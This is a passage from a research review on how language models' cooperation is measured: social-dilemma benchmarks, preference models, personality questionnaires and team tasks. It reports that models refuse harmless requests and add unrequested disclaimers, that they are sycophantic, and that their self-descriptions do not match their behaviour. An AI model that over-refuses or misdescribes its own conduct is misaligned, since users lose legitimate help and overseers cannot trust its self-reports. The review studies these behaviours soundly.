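These demands come from the 16 smaller models, because the nine larger ones never played against another language model. The highest cooperation rate among the smaller models is 56.8 per cent, so none of them matches the paper's example of a model that cooperates 70 per cent of the time without demanding less.

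Demands also vary little between models, which makes any correlation with cooperation harder to detect. An equal split is an obvious solution and a greedy demand risks getting nothing, so selfish and generous players have good reasons to ask for similar amounts. When true differences are small, noise makes up more of the measured differences. Suppose the true correlation between cooperation and demands is −0.5, with cooperative models demanding less, and half the variance in measured demands is noise. The expected correlation would then shrink to −0.35, even if cooperation were measured perfectly. With 16 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a correlation of −0.35 would run from −0.72 to 0.18, which includes zero.

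Affonso reports no correlation coefficient. Even a coefficient of zero would be compatible with a true value between −0.5 and 0.5. The paper also reports that Claude models demanded 32 to 41 per cent and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which would fit a negative correlation rather than none.

### The same models in a single round

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 69.0 and 56.8 per cent of the time in Affonso's games, but almost never in the single-round games of *CoopEval*, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues. *CoopEval* tested six models in four dilemmas, including a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price and the seller with the lower price gains at the other's expense. All the recent models nearly always defected when they played a single round.

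Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but in the public goods game it contributed about 20 per cent of the time. Even that cooperation may not reflect goodwill, because the researchers saw cases in which GPT-4o worked out which move was better for it and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

The two studies differ in at least three ways: whether the game repeats, what goal the prompt gives the model, and who the partner is. Tewolde and colleagues varied the first and third within their own study. In one condition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. In another, players got a new partner each time and saw a record of that partner's recent moves. The table shows the six models' average payoff on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

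| | Single round | Repeated, same partner | Repeated, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 10% | 77% | 41% |
| **Public goods game** | 3% | 33% | 17% |
| **Traveler's dilemma** | 6% | 36% | 4% |
| **Trust game** | 9% | 89% | 67% |

In the first two games, this share is also the average cooperation rate, because each cooperative choice adds the same amount to the total. In the trust game, it depends only on how often the first player invests, because the second player's choice divides the money without changing the total.

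*Repetition* makes by far the largest difference. It alone raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 10 to 77 per cent, since everything else in the first two columns is the same. A selfish player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 point now but, if the partner never forgives it, loses 1 point in every later round. With an 80 per cent chance of continuing, the game lasts four more rounds on average. But the models probably didn't make this calculation precisely, because their cooperation hardly changed when the researchers varied that chance between 70 and 90 per cent.

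Cooperation also depends on whether players keep the same partner. It fell from 77 to 41 per cent when partners changed between rounds, even though the new partners could see how a player had behaved. In the traveler's dilemma, there was almost no cooperation when partners changed.

The effect of *the stated goal* is harder to determine. *CoopEval* tells each model to maximise its own points, while Affonso's prompts contain only the rules, the past rounds and a request for a move. Models given the *CoopEval* instruction still cooperated often when the game repeated, but the instruction might remove cooperation that doesn't benefit the player. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32 per cent of the time in Affonso's last round, when it had nothing left to gain, but hardly ever in a single round of *CoopEval*. The shared history with a partner could also explain this difference, and neither study tested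 the instruction separately. An effect is still plausible because a similar instruction nearly ended Claude Haiku 4.5's pointless payments in the collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues.

Repetition explains much of the disagreement between the benchmarks, but not the differences between the games in the table. Cooperation was more than twice as common in the prisoner's dilemma as in the public goods game, even with the same goal, models and chance of another round. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, before any partner had defected. The public goods game has three players instead of two, which makes it harder to punish one defector without also hurting the other player.

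### Whether reasoning lowers cooperation

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in text before they answer. Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which these models cooperated less than others. In *CoopEval*, models without this training also defected, and Tewolde and colleagues speculate that providers now train all their models on text from reasoning models.

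This result doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because there was so little cooperation for reasoning to reduce. If a model always defects without reasoning, the experiment can't detect whether reasoning makes it more selfish. The comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also imperfect, because Qwen3-30B counts as non-reasoning but the prompt asked it to think step by step. Only Gemini 3 Flash played both with reasoning and without any.

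Affonso's games leave more room for an effect, and three pairs of models allow a comparison:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| **DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1** | 31.0% | 36.6% |

The first two differences are small enough to be chance. The third goes the other way, but it compares DeepSeek V3 and R1, which are separately trained models rather than one model in two modes. R1's extra cooperation also came entirely after its partner defected, when it cooperated 22.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for V3. After its partner cooperated, R1 was slightly less cooperative than V3.

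There is no strong reason to expect reasoning to raise cooperation in every game or lower it in every game. If reasoning mainly helps a model find the move that serves its goal, a selfish model should defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and might cooperate more in a repeated one. Testing this would require switching reasoning on and off in the same models, in both kinds of game, at payoffs where they sometimes cooperate. *CoopEval* comes closest, by testing Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Both versions earned 1.77 points a round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but similar payoffs could result from different mixtures of cooperating and exploiting.

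### Training that changes the order of the games

Training can raise a model's score in one game and lower it in another. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open models at three stages: the base model, trained only to predict text; the model after training on example answers; and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds and were told that another round was 99 per cent likely. These are the average cooperation rates in six of the games when models could see the last 40 rounds. The figure for the traveler's dilemma is the average claim, scaled so that the lowest allowed claim is 0 and the highest is 100.

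| | Base | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 54 | 14 | 10 |
| **Common-pool game** | 65 | 31 | 24 |
| **Public goods game** | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| **Assurance game** | 87 | 76 | 78 |
| **Traveler's dilemma** | 40 | 67 | 62 |

In the volunteer's dilemma, one player has to bear a cost for everyone to benefit. In the assurance game, a joint project pays off only if enough players join.

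Training raised the models' cooperation score in the traveler's dilemma but lowered it in the other five games in the table and in a trust game that Liu and colleagues also ran. A tester who had used only the traveler's dilemma would have concluded that training made these models more cooperative. The drops range from about 9 points in the assurance game to 44 in the prisoner's dilemma. If training had weakened a single cooperative trait, the score would not have risen in one game and fallen in six, unless high claims in the traveler's dilemma reflect something other than cooperativeness.

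But the base models' scores may not reflect much cooperativeness. In the prisoner's dilemma they cooperated about 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, and the rate stayed between 53 and 54 per cent when the benefit of cooperation to the other players fell by more than half. Some of the apparent loss of cooperation could be models learning to take the payoffs into account.

### Constant preferences behind changing choices

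A defender of the trait view can accept all these results and argue that a model's choices may change between games while its preferences stay the same. For example, a person who likes both money and fresh air will take a well-paid job in a polluted city but turn down a badly paid one there. Like the information view of framing effects, this argument is useful only if it predicts choices, which requires specifying the preferences in advance.

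Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, do this with what they call the Preference-Behavior Model. This statistical model assigns each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much a player values it:

utility = {*m* × [(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q* × |*X* − *Y*| + *eE*} / 10

*X* is the player's own money, *Y* is the partner's money and *E* is the effect on the environment. *m* is the weight on money, and *a* is the share of that weight given to the partner's money, so a player with *a* = 0 is selfish and one with *a* = 0.5 values both payoffs equally. *q* is the weight on inequality, which can be negative if the player likes being unequal, and *e* is the weight on the environment. The absolute values of *m*, *q* and *e* must add up to 1.

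Suppose a player cares only about money, with *a* = 0.2, and can pay tokens into a public good. In one version, each token returns 0.9 to the player and 0.9 to the partner. Contributing a token costs the player 0.1, which counts for 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and gives the partner 0.9, which counts for 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the player should contribute everything. In another version, both returns are 0.7. The cost now counts for 0.24 and the benefit for 0.14, so the same player should contribute nothing. The player's cooperation rate would fall from 100 to 0 per cent although *a* stayed at 0.2.

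The formula also helps interpret Claude Opus's choices in final rounds. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, when both players have earned the same so far, a player who cares only about money will cooperate with a cooperator if *a* is above 0.4, and with a defector if *a* is above 0.2. Any concern for the partner strong enough to make a player cooperate with a cooperator would therefore also make it cooperate with a defector, but Opus almost never cooperated after a defection. A dislike of inequality fits better. In the same situation, a player with *a* = 0 will cooperate with a cooperator if *q* is more than 0.4 times *m*, and will never cooperate with a defector. A wish to repay kindness would predict the same choices, but the formula has no term for it.

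### Separating preferences from mistakes

A low contribution might also be a mistake. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate five quantities besides the preferences: how consistently a player picks the option with the higher utility, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, whether it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it picks at random.

The parameter *β* (beta) controls how consistently a player chooses the action with the higher value. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(*β* × value), where the value is the utility the player expects from it. If one of two actions is worth one token more to a selfish player, the difference in value is 0.1. At *β* = 20 the player would choose the better action 88 per cent of the time, and at *β* = 0 it would choose each action half the time.

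The researchers tested three open models of about 30 billion parameters, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, in a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a common-pool game. Each game lasted one to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule was given in the prompt. The models played 500 versions of each game, with different payoffs, starting incomes and partners.

The researchers gave the same models 15 preference tests from economics and psychology. Most are one-off choices between fixed amounts for oneself, another person or an environmental cause. Ten of the tests are established, and the researchers designed the other five.

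### Preference tests and games disagree

When the models received no instructions about what to value, the preference tests and the games gave very different results. In the tests, all three models gave about equal weight to their own money and the other person's (*a* was close to 0.5). In all three games, *a* was close to 0. The models also gave less weight to the environment in the games than in the tests, and they gave almost no weight to inequality in either.

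Abels and colleagues then used the preferences from the tests to predict play in the final round of each game, where planning ahead no longer matters. In every game, each model's actual choices earned it more money than predicted. The error was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept far more for themselves and left far less for their partners than predicted.

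The researchers explain the gap by contrasting isolated tests with strategic situations in which several goals compete. But the final round of the public goods game involves little strategy, because the prompt discloses the partner's rule and the partner cannot react to the current move. The model is in effect choosing one of eleven divisions of money, as in some of the preference tests, plus an environmental effect. Uncertainty about the partner therefore can't explain the gap, but the way the choice is presented might. A model may recognise a plain question about dividing money as a test of generosity and treat a "community contribution" with a payoff formula as a problem to solve. The study can't rule out this framing effect because each game had only one description.

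This result partly supports the reply about constant preferences. The models put similarly low weight on their partner's money in three different games, as we would expect if their preferences were constant. But their preferences changed when the task changed from a game to a questionnaire-like choice. The three games also can't show whether models keep their *order*, because all three models had almost the same value of *a*.

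### What transfer between games proves

To create more variation, Abels and colleagues gave each model 24 personas, such as one that cares only about the environment or one that cares equally about its own and others' money. For the 23 personas with a definite target, the preferences estimated from the games correlated closely with the instructed ones (0.87 to 0.92). Some personas did not carry over well to every game. The purely environmental one should have had an *e* of 1, but its average estimate was 0.88 in the public goods game, 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

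Across personas, preferences estimated in one game correlated with those estimated in another about as strongly as the persona instructions did. This is good evidence that the models followed the same instruction in similar ways in different games. But the differences in preferences came from the personas, so the result is weak evidence that the models have dispositions of their own.

The researchers also predicted choices in one game with parameters estimated in another. They compared these predictions with ones that assumed an imaginary player who has exactly the persona's preferences and almost never makes a mistake. The transferred parameters predicted the model's actual choice more often in most of the 18 combinations of model, source game and target game, including every transfer to the collective-risk game. The exceptions were transfers to the common-pool game for Qwen and from the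 common-pool game to the public goods game for Muse.

The transferred parameters also gave better probabilities in every case, but much of that advantage comes from the baseline, which nearly any allowance for mistakes would beat. The baseline is an imaginary player with a *β* of 10,000. If a model picks an action worth only a tenth of a token less than the best one, this player gives that action a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰. That choice adds about 100 to the log-loss, whereas guessing evenly among the eleven actions would add 2.4.

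Predictions of the outcomes, meaning how much each player ended up with and what happened to the environment, were mixed. Every transfer from the collective-risk game beat the baseline, but every transfer from the common-pool game to the public goods game did worse than the baseline.

All these transfers carry over the five decision parameters along with the preferences, so they can't show which of the two helps predict play in the new game. If Gemma repeats its last move in every game, this habit would help predict its choices in a new game even if its preferences had changed completely. Abels and colleagues separated the two within single games by fixing the preferences at the persona's targets and re-estimating only the decision parameters. Predictions got worse in all three games, so the estimated preferences do contain information about play in the game they come from. The published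 comparison of transfer between games has no such control.

The transfer scores also leave out the condition without personas, which matters most for a model's own disposition. A more informative test would also try to predict each model's choices using another model's parameters. If Gemma's parameters from the public goods game predicted Gemma's choices in the common-pool game clearly better than Qwen's parameters did, something specific to Gemma would have carried over. But there are only three models, all nearly selfish in these games, and they may be too similar for this test to show whether anything carried over.

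## Personality questionnaires and cooperative behaviour

A language model that describes itself as agreeable may not act that way. Four recent studies compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour, and under most conditions the links were weak, absent or reversed. The studies measured related behaviours such as risk-taking, bias, honesty and giving in to a user, but none included a cooperation game, so applying their results to cooperation is an inference. The closest evidence comes from Abels and colleagues, who found that the three open models they tested were far more generous in preference tests than in games.

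Questionnaires are easy to administer, and some traits that people report in themselves, especially honesty-humility, weakly predict cooperation. Before expecting the same of language models, researchers checked whether the models' answers to different questions are related in the way people's are.

### Whether the answers fit together

People who agree that they are outgoing tend to disagree with the reversed statement that they are quiet. Their answers to a Big Five questionnaire also fall into roughly five groups, one for each trait. This pattern is called the questionnaire's *factor structure*.

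In 2023 Sühr and colleagues looked for both patterns in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long out of date. They first gave the models 50 statements that about a million people had answered online. After flipping the scores on reversed statements, they calculated an *agree bias*:

agree bias = average on ordinary statements − average on flipped statements

A consistent respondent scores about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything scores 4 (5 − 1). People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and the other two models scored about 1.5. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89 per cent of people.

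An agree bias makes a score depend on how many statements the test's designers reversed. For example, a model with a bias of 1.5 might score an average of 3.75 on ordinary statements about helpfulness and 2.25 on reversed ones. It would then score 3.0 on a test with equal numbers of each, but 3.75 on a test with no reversed statements.

The researchers then had each model answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as 100 invented personas. The items did not sort into the five traits for any model. A statistical model with five traits had a comparative fit index of 0.53 to 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.24 to 0.36 for the others, and 0.95 counts as acceptable. Because the fit was poor, the researchers could not run a multi-group test of invariance. The usual index of internal consistency was still at least 0.90 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for people.

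In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared the answers of 365 British adults with those from about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They used the HEXACO-60, a personality questionnaire that includes honesty-humility, and a second questionnaire on darker traits such as sadism and entitlement. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. For the other two models, fitting the expected six-trait structure produced either impossible values, such as correlations above 1, or no solution at all. When the researchers ran the analysis without specifying the factors in advance, the first factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reversed items. These results again ruled out a test of invariance between humans and models.

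The average scores alone would have looked more favourable than the correlations. In people, honesty-humility correlated with the dark traits at between −0.33 and −0.57. The correlations in GPT-4 were weaker, at −0.22 to −0.24, but also negative, so a researcher who looked no further might have judged the questionnaires valid for GPT-4. In GPT-3.5 they were about +0.41, so in runs where it described itself as more honest and modest, it also tended to describe itself as more sadistic.

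Sühr and colleagues built on this work in their position paper against giving AI systems human tests. Their example is a statement about being inventive, which is meant to measure openness. Its loading on openness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. Openness therefore explains 36 per cent of the variation in people's answers to it and 6 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's. The statement may work differently for GPT-4, or GPT-4 may have nothing corresponding to openness. They argue that in either case GPT-4's score does not mean what a person's score means.

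These missing structures are weak evidence about differences between models, since the variation came from repeated runs and assigned personas. The agree bias is more damaging because it means a single model's answers contradict each other.

### A different standard for simulated people

Bai and colleagues reject both invariance tests and tests of factor fit for simulated people. They instead check whether traits change with age in the simulated population as they do in human surveys, and report that the match improves as persona descriptions become more detailed.

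The human results in the other studies partly support them. The five-trait model had a fit index of only 0.71 for people in the 2023 comparison, and the six-trait model had 0.75 in the HEXACO study, both well below 0.95. (A more elaborate statistical model, with subscales and a factor for general agreement, did fit the human data about acceptably, but the software found no solution for any of the language models.)

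However, Bai and colleagues judge a persona by how closely it resembles the person described, and they say explicitly that they are not studying the model's own personality. A company may want to know whether a model will be considerate when nobody has assigned it a character. It then has no description to compare the model with, so it needs to know whether the model's questionnaire answers predict its behaviour.

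### Comparing a model with itself

The first of the four studies on behaviour is by Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-control, then set them tasks adapted from psychology:

- **Risk-taking:** deciding how many of 32 cards to turn over when some carry penalties.
- **Social bias:** pairing words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of different social groups.
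- **Honesty:** stating confidence in an answer to a factual question, then stating it again on review.
- **Sycophancy:** answering a moral dilemma, then answering it again after a user has expressed the opposite view.

Only about 24 per cent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those were in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreeableness had the highest share of associations in the human direction, at 62 per cent, but this was still within the range of chance. Of the 12 models, only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance, at 82 per cent, and one such result among 12 could easily be luck.

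The Big Five may be too general to predict specific behaviour, since even in people a broad trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific action. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, therefore tried narrower questions. It drew on the Theory of Planned Behaviour, in which the best predictor of an action is the intention to perform that particular action. A model rated whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. In people, stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

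The team tested 11 models on the same four kinds of task. They ran each model under about 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version, and correlated its answers with its behaviour across them. The questionnaire and the task shared a conversation in one condition and were in separate conversations in the other. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour matched across the two conditions.

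| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honesty** | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| **Sycophancy** | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| **Risk-taking** | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| **Social bias** | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In a shared conversation, the average for the first three tasks was 0.40, close to the human figure. The best Big Five trait reached only 0.06 or 0.07 on the same tasks. Including social bias lowers the average to 0.25, because models that stated a stronger intention to be unbiased made more stereotyped pairings. The researchers had expected this reversal, since people who try hard to suppress a bias can show it too, but a tester who relied on the models' stated intentions would still have been misled.

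For sycophancy, the self-reports in the two conditions agreed fairly well, at 0.59, but the behaviour did not agree at all. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had influenced the models, which tended to adopt whatever policy they were asked about. A similar test of cooperation could have the same problem. If a tester asked a model whether it intended to share and then had it play a public goods game in the same conversation, the question could produce the consistency the tester was looking for.

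Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66), still had a clearly positive link between questionnaire answers and behaviour in separate conversations. Qwen3-235B, the best performer in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Even the two remaining links may not reflect a lasting disposition, because the separate conversations used the same system prompt and sampling settings, which could have affected both a model's answers and its behaviour.

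Most of this evidence concerns how one model varies from run to run, but someone choosing between models needs to know how the models differ. Suppose Model P always rates its helpfulness at 4.5 and cooperates 80 per cent of the time, while Model Q always rates its own at 3 and cooperates 40 per cent of the time. A study of each model alone would find no link between rating and cooperation, because neither model's rating changes, but someone comparing the two ratings would correctly pick the more cooperative model.

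### Comparing models with one another

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared 17 models with one another. They gave the models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, along with a practical task to match each questionnaire. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to a new city, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

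The questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, with a rank correlation of 0.47. But none of the questionnaires predicted behaviour. Their correlations with behaviour were weakly positive at best, and those for sexism and racism were negative, so the models with the lowest prejudice scores tended to behave worst. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

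Problems with both measures of behaviour make the negative correlations less convincing. The sexism measure compares how often "communal" words appear in letters about women and in letters about men. The word list includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so a letter praising Kelly for "her" dedication would count as more communal than an otherwise identical letter praising Joseph for "his".

The racism measure is the gap between the neighbourhoods a model recommends to white and to Black users, on an index of income, employment and similar indicators. It partly depends on how much the model knows about American cities, because a model that can't tell rich neighbourhoods from poor ones can't steer users towards either. Gemma 3 1B, a tiny model, had a gap of almost zero. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap grew from 0.86 for the 7B model to 3.21 for the 72B. If larger models also know better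 which questionnaire answers people approve of, size alone could produce a negative correlation.

A further possibility is that questionnaires designed for people ask about the wrong things. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests this with 300 new items about habits that language models actually have, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The 25 models answered each item 30 times, and 100 of the items formed five reliable factors. The models also wrote 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. A panel of three language models rated all of these, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

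| Factor | Self-report and human raters | Self-report and AI raters | Human and AI raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsiveness** (adapts to the user, engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| **Deference** (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| **Guardedness** (refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| **Boldness** (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| **Verbosity** (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
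| **Average** | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI raters broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves matched neither group's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the human raters thought it slightly more guarded than average. Noise in the ratings can't explain the mismatch, because perfectly accurate self-descriptions could still have reached correlations of between 0.55 and 0.78 with the human ratings, far above most of those observed.

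None of the five factors is cooperativeness. Responsiveness comes closest, but a model that helps a user doesn't make the sacrifice that cooperation in a social dilemma requires.

The models' average of 0.09 in the table has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out a strong link between what models say and what they do. This doesn't show that models' self-descriptions predict their behaviour less well than people's do, because people's ratings of their own altruism also barely predicted their dictator giving in the experiment by McAuliffe and colleagues.

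### Separating the trait from the method

If questionnaires correlate with other questionnaires but not with behaviour, they may mostly reflect a habit of answering questionnaires. The standard way to check for this is a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations. In this invented example, testers measure cooperativeness and risk-taking, each with a questionnaire and a game:

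| | Cooperativeness, questionnaire | Risk-taking, questionnaire | Cooperativeness, game | Risk-taking, game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperativeness, questionnaire** | (0.95) | | | |
| **Risk-taking, questionnaire** | 0.50 | (0.95) | | |
| **Cooperativeness, game** | **0.10** | 0.05 | (0.90) | |
| **Risk-taking, game** | 0.00 | **0.15** | 0.45 | (0.90) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, all excellent. The bold figures are correlations between two measures of the same trait. They are close to zero, but would be the highest correlations outside the brackets if the tests measured traits. The highest are instead 0.50 and 0.45, between measures that share a method but not a trait. A bias towards agreeing could produce the 0.50 by raising a model's score on both questionnaires. The 0.45 could come from a habit of picking the first option, if both games listed the cooperative or risky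 option first.

Measuring the second trait is most useful when the questionnaire seems to predict behaviour. Suppose the cooperativeness questionnaire had correlated at 0.50 with the cooperation game. A tester with only those two scores might conclude that models' self-reports of cooperativeness are accurate. If the questionnaire also correlated at 0.50 with the risk game, a better explanation would be a general difference between models, such as larger models scoring higher on everything.

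A high correlation between two games may reflect a real tendency rather than a flaw in the method. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma is a gamble because the partner may defect, so a model that tends to take risks might both cooperate and gamble more. The dictator game would be a cleaner comparison because the giver faces no such risk.

Jung and colleagues published enough data to fill in part of a real matrix. Their sexism and racism questionnaires correlated with each other at 0.47, more strongly than they did with the models' behaviour, as in the invented example. The rank correlation between the two matching behaviours, calculated from the published scores of 16 models, is only about 0.10, so the behaviours may depend mostly on the particular task. With so few models, though, the true correlation between the behaviours could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6.

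The 25-model study found that changing the question format can change how models rank, even within one questionnaire. It measured each tendency with both direct statements and short scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. If the same happened with cooperativeness, the model that rated itself most cooperative would be no more likely than any other to choose the cooperative response in a scenario.

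The study's results for responsiveness suggest another shared method. The models' descriptions of themselves agreed more with AI ratings (0.53) than with human ratings (0.18) of the same models, and differences in the length and formatting of responses did not explain the gap. Language models may share an idea of a good assistant and apply it both to themselves and to one another. The gap was only just significant, and responsiveness was one of five factors, so the result could be chance. It is still a reason to check AI-graded cooperation scores against human ratings.

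### Giving a model a personality

Researchers can also tell a model what personality to have and see what changes. In one experiment in *The Personality Illusion*, prompts described the model as agreeable, and the researchers then tested whether a model's scores predicted which runs had used that prompt. Each increase of one standard deviation in self-described agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had used the prompt by roughly 50. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied those odds by between 0.95 and 1.4, depending on the style of prompt, so the behaviour had barely changed. A prompt describing strong self-control likewise changed the models' self-descriptions but had no clear effect on their risk-taking.

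Kocielnik and colleagues tried 30 detailed characters, which made the models' self-descriptions more consistent from one conversation to the next. But nine models had lacked a clearly positive link between self-report and behaviour in separate conversations, and none of them gained one.

Sycophancy may be a poor test of agreeableness, because a kind person can politely stick to a moral judgement. In *Interpolative Decoding*, Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025) used a behaviour much closer to cooperation. They steered a model between low and high honesty-humility and had it divide 100 dollars between itself and a coworker in a dictator game. The model gave more when steered towards higher honesty-humility, just as people higher in the trait tend to give more.

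Their method starts with two prompts that describe the two extremes of the trait. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next word, and the two prompts lead to different probabilities. The simplest version of the method takes a weighted average:

*P* = *λP*(high) + (1 − *λ*)*P*(low)

Suppose the model has an 80 per cent probability of offering "50" under the high prompt and a 10 per cent probability under the low one. At *λ* = 0.5 the probability is 45 per cent, and at *λ* = 0.25 it is 27.5 per cent. With this version, answers to Big Five questionnaires tended to jump from one extreme to the other. Yeh and colleagues therefore preferred a second version, which exaggerates the difference between the two sets of probabilities, because it changed the answers more gradually.

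This result is the most directly relevant to cooperation, although the dictator game is not itself a social dilemma. Researchers steered the same model to produce both generous and selfish divisions, which shows that they can control how much it gives, but not that it had any particular level of honesty-humility before they steered it.

The steering may also have come close to telling the model what to do. Honesty-humility covers fairness and greed, so a description of a high scorer probably includes being fair and not greedy. A model that splits the money evenly when given this description is following its prompt. The link between an agreeable character and changing one's mind about a moral dilemma is much less direct, which may be why the persona prompts had so little effect on sycophancy.

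Steering also does not explain why unsteered models differ. A prompt about honesty can make a model give more even if honesty-humility has nothing to do with why GPT, Claude and Gemini give different amounts without the prompt.

To find out whether models' questionnaire scores predict their behaviour, researchers would have to leave the models unsteered. They could measure each model's honesty-humility with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed statements, have the model play the dictator game in a separate conversation, and compare how the models rank on the two tests. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation as large as the 0.26 found in people, they would need about 115 unrelated models.

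## Whether game scores predict cooperation on real tasks

Someone building a team of AI agents may not care whether a cooperation score reflects a trait, as long as it predicts how well the team will work. Psychometricians use the term *predictive validity* for how closely a score tracks a later outcome the tester cares about.

A score can predict an outcome without measuring what its name suggests. Suppose a model's score in a game is its generosity plus its arithmetic skill, and its grade on a team task is its arithmetic skill plus its writing skill. If these three qualities are unrelated and vary equally, the game score and the grade will correlate at 0.5, although generosity has no effect on the grade. A buyer could use the score to choose a model for the task, but the correlation would not show that generous models make better teammates.

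A set of games can also predict an outcome best when the games measure different things. If two uncorrelated games each correlate at 0.3 with an outcome, their best combination correlates with it at 0.42. If the two games correlate with each other at 0.8, the figure is only 0.32, because the second game adds little information to the first. So the fact that several games together predict an outcome is not evidence that they measure the same trait.

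### Six games and a shared budget

Kumar and colleagues tested whether games predict teamwork with 41 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. The models came from 12 families and played six games in two groups, usually of five players each. The common-pool and weakest-link games were two of the six. The other four were:

- **Common-pool game with punishment.** After seeing what everyone took, a player can pay 1 token to reduce another player's payoff by 2.
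- **Collective-risk game.** In this version, ten players receive 10 tokens in each of ten rounds, and the group must contribute 100 in total or face a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe.
- **Public goods game.** A player can keep a token, put it in a pool that doubles it for the player's own group, or put it in a pool that multiplies it by 1.5 for both groups.
- **O-Ring game.** Workers withdraw units from a shared pool to use in production, and pay 1 point for each unit. A team's output depends on the product of its members' withdrawals, so one idle worker reduces it to zero. The name refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

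Models played close to the social optimum in 64 per cent of cases in the weakest-link game and less than 1 per cent in the common-pool game. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models are much better at coordinating than at managing a shared resource, and have no uniform tendency to help others.

Some of the difference may come from a tendency to choose large numbers. The best choice is 10 in the weakest-link game and 0 in the common-pool game, so a model that always answered 10 would look perfectly cooperative in the first and perfectly selfish in the second. The small models Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 1B came close to this, choosing efforts of 9.9 to 10 and taking 9.5 to 10 units from the common pool. In the collective-risk game, such models contributed about 9 tokens a round, when 1 from each of the ten players would have been enough.

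For the team tasks, the researchers had copies of each model analyse a dataset and write a scientific report. Four teams of two or three agents handled the data, modelling, evaluation and writing. Agents could run code, message other teams and ask them to redo work, and all agents shared one output budget. The researchers varied the dataset, the team size, the size of the budget and whether agents could see the budget, which produced 3,473 conditions and more than 15,000 completed runs. A language model then graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

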